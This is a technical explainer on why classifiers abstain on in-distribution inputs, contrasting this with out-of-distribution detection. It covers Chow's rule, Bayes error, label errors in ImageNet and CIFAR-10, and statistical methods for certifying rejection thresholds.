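# Abstaining on familiar inputs: why classifiers withhold predictions on in-distribution data, and how this differs from out-of-distribution detection

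## Two reasons to withhold a prediction

A classifier assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph. Its developers fit it to labelled examples, which statistical theory treats as independent draws from one probability distribution over inputs and labels, called the training distribution. An ordinary classifier returns a label for every input, even when the label is little better than a guess. Abstention, which much of the literature calls rejection, means withholding the prediction on some inputs, usually to pass them to a person or another system.

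A classifier may withhold a prediction for two reasons. It may be unreliable on an input even though the input is of the kind it was trained on. Or the input may come from a different distribution, in which case a good record on familiar inputs is poor evidence about this one. Methods for the two cases often use the same scores and thresholds, so the two problems are easy to confuse.

An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the training distribution, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different one. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) gives the OOD example of a picture of an aeroplane sent to a classifier for cats and dogs. These definitions concern only the source of an input, so an ID photograph can look odd and an OOD input can look ordinary.

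### Coverage, selective risk and confidence

A classifier that abstains needs one function to assign labels and another to decide whether to release them. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, call this pair (f, g) a selective classifier, where f(x) is the label and g(x) is 1 if the system releases it and 0 if it withholds it. Coverage and selective risk measure how well the classifier performs. Coverage is the share of inputs that receive a prediction, E[g(x)]. Selective risk is the error rate among released predictions, E[ℓ(f(x), y) g(x)] / E[g(x)], where ℓ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one.

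In one experiment, a network that sorts the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes had an error rate of 6.46% without abstaining. With an abstention rule tuned to a target error of 1%, it classified 78.56% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong.

The component g is usually a threshold on a confidence score computed for each input. Neural network classifiers commonly end in a softmax, a function that turns the network's raw outputs into positive numbers that sum to one. The largest of these numbers is the maximum softmax probability (MSP). Geifman and El-Yaniv use this as a confidence score and call it "softmax response". In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed MSP as a baseline for predicting whether the classifier will err on an example and for detecting whether the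 example comes from a different distribution, which they stated as separate problems. MSP became the standard baseline for both, and this has probably made the two problems much harder to tell apart.

### Ambiguity and novelty

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), distinguishes two types of rejection, ambiguity and novelty. Ambiguity rejection applies in regions of the input space where the model fails to reproduce the true relation between inputs and labels, either because the classes overlap there or because the chosen type of model cannot represent the boundary between them. Novelty rejection applies to inputs that are too unlike anything in the training data. This can happen because a sensor broke, an adversary tampered with the input, conditions drifted after training, or the training set left out some situation.

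Rejecting novel inputs and rejecting ambiguous ones require different information. To judge novelty, a system only needs to compare the input with the training data, so engineers can place the rejector in front of the classifier to filter out novel inputs before the classifier runs. A rejector for ambiguity needs information from the classifier itself, most often its output. Hendrickx and colleagues observe that rejectors that share nothing with the classifier typically handle only novelty.

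"Novelty" and "OOD" are related but don't mean the same thing. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) uses "novelty" to cover both distribution shift and inputs that are merely rare. A hairless cat that appears once in many thousand pet photographs is ID by the definition above, but a novelty rejector may well withhold a prediction on it.

The two ideas also have separate histories. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described an optimum rule for trading errors against rejections, which withholds the decision when no class is probable enough. Hellman (1970), in *The Nearest Neighbor Classification Rule with a Reject Option*, studied a rule for cases where the probabilities are unknown and only labelled examples are available. The rule finds the k training examples nearest to the input and rejects the input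 if fewer than a set number of them share a class. Hellman assumed that every observation comes from one of two known classes, so the analysis does not cover inputs from neither.

Novelty entered the statistical theory of rejection later, under the name of distance rejection. Le Capitaine and Frélicot (2012), in *A family of measures for best top-n class-selective decision rules*, credit Dubuisson and Masson, in a paper of 1993, with first putting a threshold on the mixture density, which measures how common an input is when all the known classes are taken together. (The survey's references for novelty rejection go back somewhat further, to a paper of 1985 with Dubuisson as first author.)

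*On-board diagnosis of car catalytic converters using statistical pattern recognition* (Boatas, Dubuisson and Dillies-Peltier, 1999) shows the practical need for both. The training data came from one fresh catalyst and one aged catalyst, because ageing a catalyst takes long and expensive runs on an engine bench. Cars on the road have catalysts in every state between these two, and some in a worse state than the aged one. The system therefore withheld a diagnosis for ambiguity when neither class reached a posterior probability (its probability given the input) of 0.7, and for distance when the estimated density fell below 0.02. Boatas et al. point out that ambiguity rejection alone does not detect unknown classes.

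### Three groups of inputs

Every input to a deployed classifier is one of three kinds: an ID input that the classifier labels correctly, an ID input that it labels wrongly, or an OOD input. For the cat-and-dog classifier, an ideal version of each tool would behave as follows.

| Input and label | Group | Abstention for likely error | OOD detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat, labelled "cat" | Correctly classified ID | Release | Pass |
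| A dog seen from behind, labelled "cat" | Misclassified ID | Withhold | Pass |
| An aeroplane, labelled "dog" | OOD | Outside the problem | Flag |

Abstention for poor performance separates correctly classified ID inputs from misclassified ones, while OOD detection separates all ID inputs from OOD inputs. A perfect OOD detector would therefore not change the classifier's error rate on ID inputs, because it would accept all of them, including the misclassified dog seen from behind.

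The formal statements of the two problems bear this out. Narasimhan and colleagues write P_in for the training distribution, P_out for the foreign one, h for the classifier and r for the rejector, with r(x) = 1 for a rejection. The task in selective classification is to choose h and r so as to

minimise P_in(y ≠ h(x), r(x) = 0), subject to P_in(r(x) = 1) ≤ b,

where b is a budget for rejections. The task in OOD detection is to choose r so as to

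minimise P_out(r(x) = 0), subject to P_in(r(x) = 1) ≤ b.

Unlike selective classification, the OOD problem uses P_out and does not use the true label y. The constraint has the same form in both, but b has a different meaning. In selective classification, b is an allowance for rejections, which a good rejector uses on inputs the classifier would get wrong. In OOD detection, b caps false alarms, and rejecting an ID input counts as a false alarm even if the classifier would have got it wrong. Withholding the label on the dog seen from behind is therefore a success in selective classification but a mistake in OOD detection. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) calls detecting a confidently misclassified ID sample "structurally distinct" from flagging an OOD input.

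People who deploy a classifier usually want protection from both misclassified ID inputs and OOD inputs. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) proposes two successive checks, each with its own score and threshold. The first checks whether the input is ID and, if it is, the second checks whether the predicted label can be trusted. The paper's scoring counts every accepted OOD input as a failure. That is right for the aeroplane, since neither available label could be correct. It is less obviously right under covariate shift, where the inputs change but the correct labels stay the same. For example, a cat photographed with a new camera is OOD by definition, but the label "cat" may still be correct.

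### Two normal distributions

A one-dimensional example shows how the two reasons differ. Two classes, minus and plus, occur equally often, and each produces a single measurement x. In both classes, x is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, but its mean is −1 for minus and +1 for plus. Suppose the designer knows both distributions perfectly, so no error comes from poor learning.

Two quantities matter at each x. The density f(x), which is the average of the two bell curves, measures how typical the measurement is of the training distribution. The class posterior measures how clearly the measurement favours one class. Dividing the height of the plus curve by that of the minus curve gives e^(2x), so Bayes' rule yields

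P(plus | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2x)).

The density is highest at x = 0, where it is 0.242, so this is the most typical measurement. Yet the formula gives each class a probability of one half there, and a classifier that answers anyway will be wrong half the time, however much training data its developers collect. Ambiguity is the only reason to withhold a prediction here. A detector that treats high uncertainty as a sign that an input is out-of-distribution (OOD) would wrongly flag x = 0. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a popular family of OOD detectors makes this mistake.

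At x = 8 the position is reversed. The density is about 5 in a trillion, some 50 billion times lower than at zero, yet the formula gives the class plus a probability of 0.9999999 and the class minus about one chance in nine million. Both classes make a measurement of 8 extremely improbable, but the class minus makes it far more so. The division in Bayes' rule keeps only this relative difference, because the resulting probabilities must sum to one. Le Capitaine and Frélicot give this constraint as a reason to prefer scores based on distance, which need not sum to one, when a system has to tell the two kinds of rejection apart.

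Hellman's rule would also accept this input. The nearest neighbours of 8 are the rightmost training examples, nearly all from the class plus, and the rule counts how many neighbours agree, regardless of their distance from the input. Neural networks can also assign high confidence to inputs unlike their training data. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average MSP was 91%.

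Applied to this example for illustration, the thresholds from the catalyst study withhold predictions on separate parts of the line. Requiring a posterior of at least 0.7 withholds predictions for x between −0.42 and 0.42, about 20% of ID inputs. Requiring a density of at least 0.02 withholds them for x below −3.15 or above 3.15, which is 1.6% of ID inputs. The class formula picks the right label for more than 99.8% of those inputs, so the density test would raise the error rate among the remaining ID predictions.

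The only reason to withhold a prediction at x = 8 is doubt that the input came from the training distribution, and that doubt depends on what else might have produced the measurement. Suppose that one input in a million comes from a faulty sensor whose readings are spread evenly between −10 and 10. A reading of 8 is then about 11,000 times more likely to come from the faulty sensor than from the two classes, so its near-certain label is worthless. The sensor produces readings near 0 just as often as readings near 8, but a reading near 0 is almost five million times more likely to come from the two classes. Neither the density nor the posterior can identify a faulty reading near 0 as OOD, though it is as much an OOD input as a faulty reading of 8.

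A single procedure can produce both kinds of rejection and still distinguish them, provided that the designer chooses a suitable measure of strangeness. Conformal prediction tests each possible label by computing the share of known examples that are at least as strange as the new input would be with that label, and it keeps the labels for which the share exceeds a chosen level. With two classes, Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues interpret a result with both labels as ambiguity and a result with no label as novelty. That interpretation fits the two normal distributions if "strange" means far from the mean of the class. At a level of 5%, the procedure then keeps both labels at x = 0 and neither at x = 8. But the interpretation fails if "strange" means having a low posterior probability. At x = 8 the label plus then looks ordinary, and the system releases it. At x = 0 each label gets a share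 of about 16%, so at a level of 20% the procedure keeps neither, and the most typical measurement counts as a novelty.

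## Why classifiers err on inputs like their training data

Even a designer who knows both normal distributions perfectly cannot build a classifier that is always right. The best rule is to predict "plus" when the measurement is above 0 and "minus" when it is below. Zero is one standard deviation above the mean of the class minus, so the rule mislabels the 15.9% of that class's measurements that are above 0. By symmetry, it also mislabels 15.9% of measurements from the class plus, so its overall error rate is 15.9%.

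Statisticians call the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach the Bayes error. For two classes, Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, write it as

Err* = E[min{η(x), 1 − η(x)}],

where η(x) is the posterior probability of plus. The best rule picks the more probable class, so its chance of error at x is the probability of the other class. That chance is 50% at x = 0, 12% at x = 1 and 2% at x = 2, and its average over all inputs is 15.9%.

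Real classifiers usually have error rates above this floor. The training data may contain wrong labels or too few examples, the model may be too simple, or it may be poorly trained. These causes call for different remedies.

### Classes that overlap

The designer already uses the best rule for a single reading, so more examples or a larger model would not lower the 15.9% error rate, but a better measurement would. If the system averages two readings with independent noise, the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.71, and the best rule's error rate falls to 7.9%. Hendrickx and colleagues likewise suggest that classes may overlap because the data lack a feature that would separate them.

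In *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) trained small neural networks on artificial data of this kind, with between two and about a thousand examples per class. As the number of examples increased, the error rate approached the known Bayes error.

Ishida and colleagues also estimated the error floor for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, by collecting several people's labels for each test picture. The estimated floor for telling shirts, dresses, coats, pullovers and T-shirts from everything else was 3.48%. A standard network erred on 3.85% when they scored it against labels drawn from the same votes, so it had little room to improve. The pictures measure only 28 by 28 pixels, and the researchers note that the original photographs are much clearer. Sharper pictures would probably lower the floor, as a second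 reading does for the two normal distributions.

### What human disagreement measures

The largest study of disagreement on CIFAR-10 is CIFAR-10H, which Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) describe in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*. They showed all 10,000 test images, at their usual 32 by 32 pixels, to 2,571 online participants and collected 511,400 judgments, about 51 per image. Networks trained on the share of votes each label received averaged 84.5% accuracy on other CIFAR-10 images, compared with 83.5% for networks trained on single labels, so the votes contain useful information. *Human-in-the-loop* (2023) picks out a photograph of a cat that participants disagreed about and one of a deer that they could not identify.

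*Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) compared these votes with the predictions of eight networks. The people were unanimous on 35.7% of the images and the networks on 83.5%. On half the images, the networks all agreed but the people did not, which Singh and Pakrashi regard as a critical failure.

In CIFAR-10, the share of images without a unanimous vote greatly overstates how many are hard to classify, because one dissenting vote in about 51 is enough to break unanimity. If every participant clicked a wrong label at random 2% of the time, only about 36% of images would get a unanimous vote even if none were ambiguous. Careless clicks cannot explain all the dissenting votes, however, since these tend to fall on similar classes, such as dog for cat or horse for deer.

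Their second dataset, FER+, gives better evidence of overlap. Up to ten people labeled each photograph of a face with one of eight emotions, and they were unanimous on only 28.0% of the test images. With so few votes per image, random clicking would have to produce a wrong label about 12% of the time to explain that figure.

Human votes can also overstate the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve. Ushio and colleagues used CIFAR-10H to estimate it for a simpler task, telling animals from vehicles. Their estimate was higher than the 0.05% error rate of a Vision Transformer, a type of neural network. Ishida and colleagues had found the same conflict and suspected that the network was overfitted to the test set, but on freshly collected images its error rate rose and still stayed below the estimate. Ushio and colleagues attribute the conflict to how the labels were collected.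 CIFAR-10 was built by searching for pictures by class name, shrinking them and having people remove the mislabelled ones, whereas CIFAR-10H participants had to name the class from the shrunken picture alone. Part of their disagreement therefore reflects how hard it is for people to make out tiny pictures, a difficulty that a network may not share.

### Wrong labels

Suppose two classes separate perfectly, but labellers flip 5% of the labels at random. A classifier that predicts every true class correctly will then show an error rate of 5% on the test set. In the training set, random flips do less harm as the number of examples grows, because the correct labels outnumber the wrong ones. Systematic labelling mistakes persist, because further examples from the same labellers repeat them.

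Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten well-known datasets for wrong labels. An algorithm flagged images whose labels a trained model gave a low probability, and five online workers then checked each flagged image. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. The workers confirmed 54 errors among the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images (0.54%) and 2,916 among the 50,000 ImageNet validation images (5.83%). Both counts are lower bounds, because nobody checked the images that the algorithm did not flag.

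The true figure for ImageNet seems to be about twice as high. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, trained seven annotators to relabel all 50,000 images and draw a box around every object that a viewer notices at once. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. A third of the images needed more than one label, and 3.8% showed no object from any of the 1,000 classes. One photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" shows a sidewinder, which looks almost the same to non-experts. The annotators identified the snake by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah, information that is not in the image. They were not animal experts and could see suggestions from models, so the new labels will contain errors too.

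Wrong labels account for a large part of the errors that current classifiers share. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) tested 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet and scored them with new annotations. All 66 missed the original label on 1,892 images. Among those with a clear new annotation, 61% had a wrong label, 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects, and 11% showed a single, correctly labelled object. The study is a single-author preprint, and AI coding agents ran its experiments, but the share of wrong labels is higher, at 69%, under an older relabelling of the same images.

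These figures are for images that every classifier got wrong. A single ResNet-50, a common network, misclassified a quarter of the validation images, and only 28% of those had a wrong label. Error rates are much lower on CIFAR-10, where Guo's best classifier misclassified 0.8% of the test images. The most common human vote contradicts the label on the same share of test images.

Correcting the test labels does not eliminate all errors. EVA-02, the most accurate of the ten models that Volkov and colleagues tested, still erred on 8.6% of images under the new labels. Their results imply that two-thirds of those errors fall on images whose original label the annotators rejected. Such images may be hard for both people and machines, but EVA-02 may also have learned the original labellers' mistakes. On the rejected images with a single label, it was right 36% of the time, compared with 46% for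 GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model that did far worse than EVA-02 on the rest. Northcutt and colleagues similarly found that on mislabelled test images, larger networks matched the wrong labels more often than smaller ones did, and the corrected labels less often. More careful labelling is therefore a better remedy than a larger model.

### Weak models, scarce examples and poor training

Sometimes a larger model is the right remedy. Suppose a blood test gives readings around 0 for healthy patients, around −4 for half of the ill patients and around +4 for the other half. Each group's readings have a standard deviation of 1, and half of all patients are ill. A classifier that can use only one cut-off will miss one of the two groups of ill patients and err on at least 27% of all patients, however many training examples it has. A classifier with two cut-offs can reduce this to 3.2%. However, Hendrickx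 and colleagues warn that more flexible models often need more data and overfit more easily, so a larger model can do worse when examples are scarce.

More data reliably removes only one of these causes, the shortage of examples. In the example of the two normal distributions, a designer who has only a sample must place the cut-off halfway between the sample's two class averages. With two examples per class, the cut-off typically misses 0 by about 0.5, which raises the error rate from 15.9% to 18.8%. With 200 examples per class, it typically misses by 0.05, and the error rate is back at 15.9%.

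Rare subgroups stay scarce even in large datasets. If one pet photograph in 10,000 shows a hairless cat, a random training set of 10,000 photographs has a 37% chance of containing none. Getting a hundred photographs of hairless cats by random sampling would take about a million photographs. Searching for them directly takes less effort, but it changes the distribution the training set represents.

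Training can also go wrong when the data and the model are both adequate. Developers fit neural networks by adjusting their parameters in many small steps. If a run for the two normal distributions stopped with the cut-off at 1 instead of 0, the classifier would err on 26% of inputs. Longer or better training would correct the cut-off, unlike more examples or better measurements. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) breaks down the gap between real and ideal abstention by cause, but it puts faulty optimisation in the same remainder as distribution shift and doesn't estimate its effect separately.

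Poor training can also distort a classifier's probabilities. When Ishida and colleagues estimated the Bayes error from their networks' probabilities, the estimate was too low in three of four set-ups because the networks were overconfident. This did not happen when they trained the networks on the true class probabilities instead of single labels.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data, as when classes overlap, and remains even for someone who knows the true class posterior. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a weak model, too few examples or poor training, and fixing these can reduce it. Wrong labels don't fit neatly into either category. Randomly flipped labels act like overlapping classes, but a classifier can learn systematic labeling errors so thoroughly that it shows no uncertainty.

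A common way to estimate the two is to train several models and compare their predictions. Entropy measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability, and it satisfies

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + disagreement between the models.

Suppose the models' average prediction for a photograph is 50% cat and 50% dog. If every model gives 50–50, the disagreement is zero and the uncertainty counts as aleatoric. If half the models are certain of "cat" and the other half of "dog", the average entropy is zero and the uncertainty counts as epistemic. Singh and Pakrashi calculated this disagreement for their eight networks, expecting it to be high where people disagree. The networks' disagreement followed human disagreement only a little better than their individual uncertainty did. That is less surprising if the networks disagree mainly because of what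 they failed to learn, while people disagree mainly because the picture is unclear.

Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can each arise on both ID and OOD inputs. A photograph of a hairless cat is ID, but if the training set contained no hairless cats, models trained on it may well disagree about the label, and the epistemic uncertainty is high. Adding a few hundred photographs of hairless cats to the training set would reduce that uncertainty, although the original photograph was already ID.

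The equation also fails for OOD inputs. When the faulty sensor reads 0, the uncertainty about the label is purely aleatoric, because the designer knows the posterior exactly. When it reads 8, there is hardly any uncertainty about the label, aleatoric or epistemic.

### Rare inputs and the edge of the distribution

Rare ID inputs are not always hard. In the example of the two normal distributions, the rarest measurements are the easiest to classify. In ImageNet, some rare kinds of image are harder than average and others are not. Volkov and colleagues marked 410 of the 31,448 single-label images as containing "renditions", which are toys, drawings or other imitations of objects. EfficientNetV2, a network trained on labelled images, classified 79.0% of them correctly, almost ten percentage points below its accuracy on all single-label images. Only 228 images showed objects seen in a mirror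 or in water, yet seven of the ten models were slightly more accurate on these than overall.

Such weaknesses barely change the overall error rate. The drop on renditions amounts to about 40 extra mistakes, which lower EfficientNetV2's accuracy on single-label images by 0.13 percentage points. An unusual view can also look like a labelling mistake. The algorithm that Northcutt and colleagues used flagged the label "airplane" on a picture taken from a cockpit looking out over the runway, although the label was correct.

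It is often impossible to tell whether a rare input is ID, because the definition depends on the training distribution and developers have only a sample from it. A training set of 10,000 photographs will contain no hairless cats if such cats never occur in the distribution, but it is also quite likely to contain none if they make up one photograph in 10,000. Developers must also decide what belongs to a class. Volkov and colleagues introduced the mark for renditions partly because their annotators kept asking whether a toy gun counts as a gun.

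Even ImageNet's validation set, the standard ID test set, does not fully fit the definition of ID data. Volkov and colleagues point to earlier work that found a distribution shift between ImageNet's training and validation images. In addition, 3.8% of the validation images, almost 1,900 photographs, contain no object from the 1,000 classes, so no available label is right. Researchers who use the validation set as ID data count it as a false alarm when a detector flags one of these photographs, even though the classifier can avoid an error only by withholding its prediction.

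## When to abstain: the cost rule and the threshold

Withholding a prediction avoids a possible error but leaves work for someone else, such as a person who examines the photograph or a laboratory that repeats the blood test. Abstaining makes sense only when the expected cost of an error is higher than the cost of that work. Chow's 1970 rule turns this comparison into an exact threshold if the designer knows the true class posterior.

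### Chow's rule

Suppose that a correct prediction costs nothing, an error costs 1 and a rejection costs d. Let m(x) be the posterior of the most probable class at input x. If the system releases that class as its label, it errs with probability 1 − m(x), so the expected cost is 1 − m(x). No other label has a lower expected cost. A rejection costs d whatever the true class is. The system should therefore

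reject x if m(x) < 1 − d,

and otherwise release the most probable label. (When m(x) equals 1 − d, both choices cost the same.) The overall expected cost is an average over inputs, so taking the cheaper option at every input also minimises the total.

Only the ratio of the two costs matters. If a human check costs £2 and an error costs £50, d is 0.04, and the system should release only labels with a posterior of at least 0.96. Narasimhan and colleagues weight an error by 1 − c and a rejection by c, which gives the same rule with d = c/(1 − c). With two classes, the more probable class has a posterior of at least 0.5, so a system with d above 0.5 would never abstain. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) accordingly describes the cost of a rejection as a number between 0 and 1/2.

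In the example of the two normal distributions, the posterior of the more probable class is 1 / (1 + e^(−2|x|)). With d = 0.1, the rule rejects an input when this posterior is below 0.9, or equivalently when |x| is below ½ ln 9 ≈ 1.10. The table compares this threshold with four others. In its last column, each error counts as 1 and each rejection as 0.1.

| Posterior required | Rejects \|x\| below | Coverage | Selective risk | Expected cost per input |
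|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 100% | 15.9% | 0.159 |
| 0.73 | 0.50 | 75.8% | 8.8% | 0.091 |
| 0.90 | 1.10 | 47.9% | 3.7% | 0.070 |
| 0.95 | 1.50 | 31.5% | 2.0% | 0.075 |
| 0.98 | 2.00 | 16.0% | 0.8% | 0.085 |

The threshold of 0.90 has the lowest expected cost, consistent with the rule. In this example, sending every input to a person would cost 0.100 per input, which is less than using the classifier alone. Using the classifier and a person together costs 0.070.

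With a threshold of 0.90, the released predictions have an average error rate of 3.7%. A prediction right at the threshold has a 10% chance of being wrong, but most released predictions are well above the threshold and much less likely to be wrong. The classifier would have labelled 73% of the rejected inputs correctly.

*Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) gives a form of the rule that allows some errors to cost more than others. For each input x, the system computes the expected cost of every possible label. The lowest of these is the conditional risk, r(x), and the system rejects the input if r(x) is greater than the rejection cost, d. Suppose that calling an ill patient healthy costs 1, calling a healthy patient ill costs 0.2, and a rejection costs 0.1. If the probability of illness is p, the label "healthy" has an expected cost of p and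 the label "ill" has an expected cost of 0.2(1 − p). The system should answer "healthy" when p is below 0.1, answer "ill" when p is above 0.5, and abstain in between. A single threshold on the top posterior would be wrong here, because the system releases "ill" at a probability of 51% but withholds "healthy" at 89%.

### Fixing the coverage or the error rate instead

The cost of a rejection can be hard to state. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver, and Franc and colleagues point out that errors and rejections may not even have the same units. Developers can avoid the question by fixing either coverage or selective risk and optimising the other. Franc and colleagues study both versions, using names that they credit to a paper by Pietraszek from 2005:

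- The bounded-abstention model looks for the lowest selective risk with coverage of at least ω. It suits a clinic whose specialists can review only so many scans a day.
- The bounded-improvement model looks for the highest coverage with selective risk of at most λ. It suits a laboratory that has promised its customers an error rate below 2%.

Franc and colleagues prove that the same kind of strategy is optimal for both models and for Chow's model with explicit costs. The system chooses the label with the lowest expected cost and abstains when the conditional risk r(x) is above a threshold. To see why, suppose a system releases predictions on some inputs with a 20% chance of error and rejects equally common inputs with a 10% chance. Swapping the two groups would lower the selective risk without changing coverage, so the original system was not optimal.

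For the two normal distributions, the best system with 80% coverage rejects inputs with |x| below 0.41 and has a selective risk of 9.8%. The best system with a selective risk of 5% rejects inputs with |x| below 0.91 and covers 57% of inputs. Its predictions at |x| = 0.91 have a 14% chance of being wrong, almost three times the target, but its many safer predictions bring the average down to 5%.

Fixing an error rate also fixes how bad an error is relative to a rejection, even if nobody states the ratio. Chow's rule with d = 0.14 would produce the same system as the 5% target, so that system treats an error as about seven times as bad as a rejection. Developers who find that ratio absurd for their application have probably chosen the wrong target.

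When many inputs share exactly the same conditional risk, the general strategy may need to release a random fraction of them. Suppose that half of all inputs carry no risk, the other half carry a risk of 10%, and the target error rate is 2%. Releasing only the safe half gives 50% coverage, while releasing everything gives an error rate of 5%. The best system releases all the safe inputs and a random quarter of the others, which gives an error rate of exactly 2% and a coverage of 62.5%. With explicit costs, randomisation is never necessary, because predicting and abstaining have the same expected cost for inputs at the threshold.

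It is not entirely clear how much of this result was new. Franc and colleagues say the optimal strategies for the two constrained models were previously known only in special cases. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* credits Chow with solving both the fixed-cost version and the version with a limited rejection rate in 1957. The two papers agree on the form of the best rule.

The result also holds for a classifier that does not always choose the best label, as long as r(x) is that classifier's own chance of error. For the constrained models, a confidence score only has to rank inputs correctly, because developers can tune the threshold to reach the required coverage or error rate. Applying Chow's threshold of 1 − d directly to a score requires the score to be a correct probability.

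### Setting the threshold on held-out data

Developers rarely know the true posterior. They usually have a trained network, a confidence score such as MSP, and some labelled examples kept out of training. Training examples are a poor substitute for these held-out examples because networks usually do better on them than on new inputs, which makes a loose threshold look safe.

To set a threshold, developers sort the held-out examples by confidence and count the errors added as they lower the threshold. Suppose that, out of 1,000 examples, the 500 most confident predictions include 5 errors, the next 100 include 8, and the 100 after those include 14. If an error costs 1 and a rejection costs 0.1, rejecting a group of 100 costs 10, while accepting it costs 8 for the first group and 14 for the second. The threshold should therefore go between the two groups. This method applies Chow's rule to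 observed frequencies instead of known probabilities.

Developers can set a threshold for a fixed coverage without labels. For 80% coverage, they choose the score that 80% of the held-out inputs exceed. Setting a threshold for a target selective risk requires labels, and the observed error rate may be low by luck.

Suppose that the developers fixed the threshold beforehand, and that 5 of the 500 accepted validation inputs turn out to be errors. The observed selective risk is 1%. To find an upper limit for the true selective risk b, they can ask how high it could be before seeing so few errors became implausible. The one-sided 95% limit is the solution of

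Σ C(500, j) bʲ (1 − b)^(500 − j) = 0.05, with the sum running from j = 0 to 5,

where C(500, j) is the number of ways to choose j inputs out of 500. The solution is about 2.1%. If the true rate were that high, the developers would expect between 10 and 11 errors and would see five or fewer only one time in twenty.

This exact binomial calculation gives a much tighter bound than some simpler formulas. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the gap between the observed and true error rates without using the fact that errors are rare. Its one-sided form gives a limit of 6.5% for the same data.

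The limit depends on how many inputs the system accepts, not how many the developers collected. One error in 100 accepted inputs is also an observed rate of 1%, but the upper limit is 4.7%. Certifying an error rate below 1% with 95% confidence takes at least 299 accepted inputs, even if the classifier makes no errors on them. A strict threshold needs a large validation set because only a small part of the set will pass it.

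The 2.1% limit is not valid if the developers tried many thresholds on the same 1,000 examples and kept the one that looked best. Any threshold can look safer than it is by chance, and picking the best result makes it more likely that the chosen threshold is one of these. A simple correction divides the permitted chance of failure by the number of thresholds. With ten thresholds chosen in advance, the permitted chance for each falls from 5% to 0.5%, and the upper limit for 5 errors in 500 rises to 2.8%.

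Developers can avoid this correction by choosing the threshold on one set of examples and calculating the limit on another. They can also list the thresholds in advance and test them in a fixed order, starting with the strictest and stopping at the first failure. The search can end on an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one on the list passes its test. Because the list was fixed before the data came in, the chance of that is at most 5%. *Learn then Test* (2021) also uses exact binomial tests to set thresholds, and demonstrates them on ImageNet with a target error rate of 15% and a 10% chance of failure.

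### Selection with guaranteed risk

In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv combined the binomial limit with a search for the best threshold, in an algorithm that they called selection with guaranteed risk (SGR). The user supplies a trained classifier, a confidence score, m labelled examples, a target risk r* and a permitted chance of failure δ. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Sort the examples from least to most confident.
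2. Set the threshold to the score of the example in the middle of the current search range, which at first is the whole list.
3. Count the accepted examples and the errors among them, and calculate the binomial upper limit. The permitted chance of failure for this one test is δ/k, where k is log₂ m rounded up.
4. If the limit is below r*, continue in the less confident half of the range, since the system may be able to accept more inputs. Otherwise, continue in the more confident half.
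5. After k tests, return the last threshold together with its upper limit.

With 1,000 examples, the search takes ten steps. The algorithm returns a threshold even when none meets the target. In that case the limit that comes with the threshold is higher than r*, so the user should check it.

Geifman and El-Yaniv prove their guarantee by adding up the chances of failure over the k tests. They treat the thresholds as fixed in advance, but each threshold after the first depends on errors in the same sample. Dividing δ among all the thresholds the search might reach would fix this, but with 1,000 possible thresholds it would raise the error limit for 5 errors in 500 from 2.8% to 4.0%. The weakness probably matters little in practice. In all 38 settings they report, the error rate on separate test images stayed below the calculated limit, although many settings shared the same network and images.

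The ImageNet experiments used about 25,000 images to set the threshold and a similar number to test it, with δ at 0.1%. The experiments used two networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, with MSP as the confidence score.

| Target error rate | VGG-16 coverage | ResNet-50 coverage | ResNet-50 test error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 23.2% | 25.9% | 1.64% |
| 5% | 42.8% | 48.8% | 4.74% |
| 10% | 59.5% | 65.0% | 9.88% |
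| 20% | 81.5% | 86.8% | 19.55% |

On an easier version of the task, where a prediction is correct if the right label is among the network's top five, ResNet-50 met a 2% error target with 59.4% coverage. These coverage figures are now mainly of historical interest because newer networks make fewer errors. ResNet-50 had to reject about a third of the images to reach a 10% error rate, while the EVA-02 network that Volkov and colleagues tested has an error rate of 8.6% without rejecting any. The comparison is rough because the 8.6% figure is based on their corrected labels.

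The guarantee also covers only agreement with the dataset's labels, which can be wrong. A 2% target means the system disagrees with the label on at most 2% of the images it accepts. If about 12% of ImageNet's original labels are wrong, as Volkov and colleagues found, the system will be correct in some of those disagreements, and in some of the agreements both the system and the label will be wrong.

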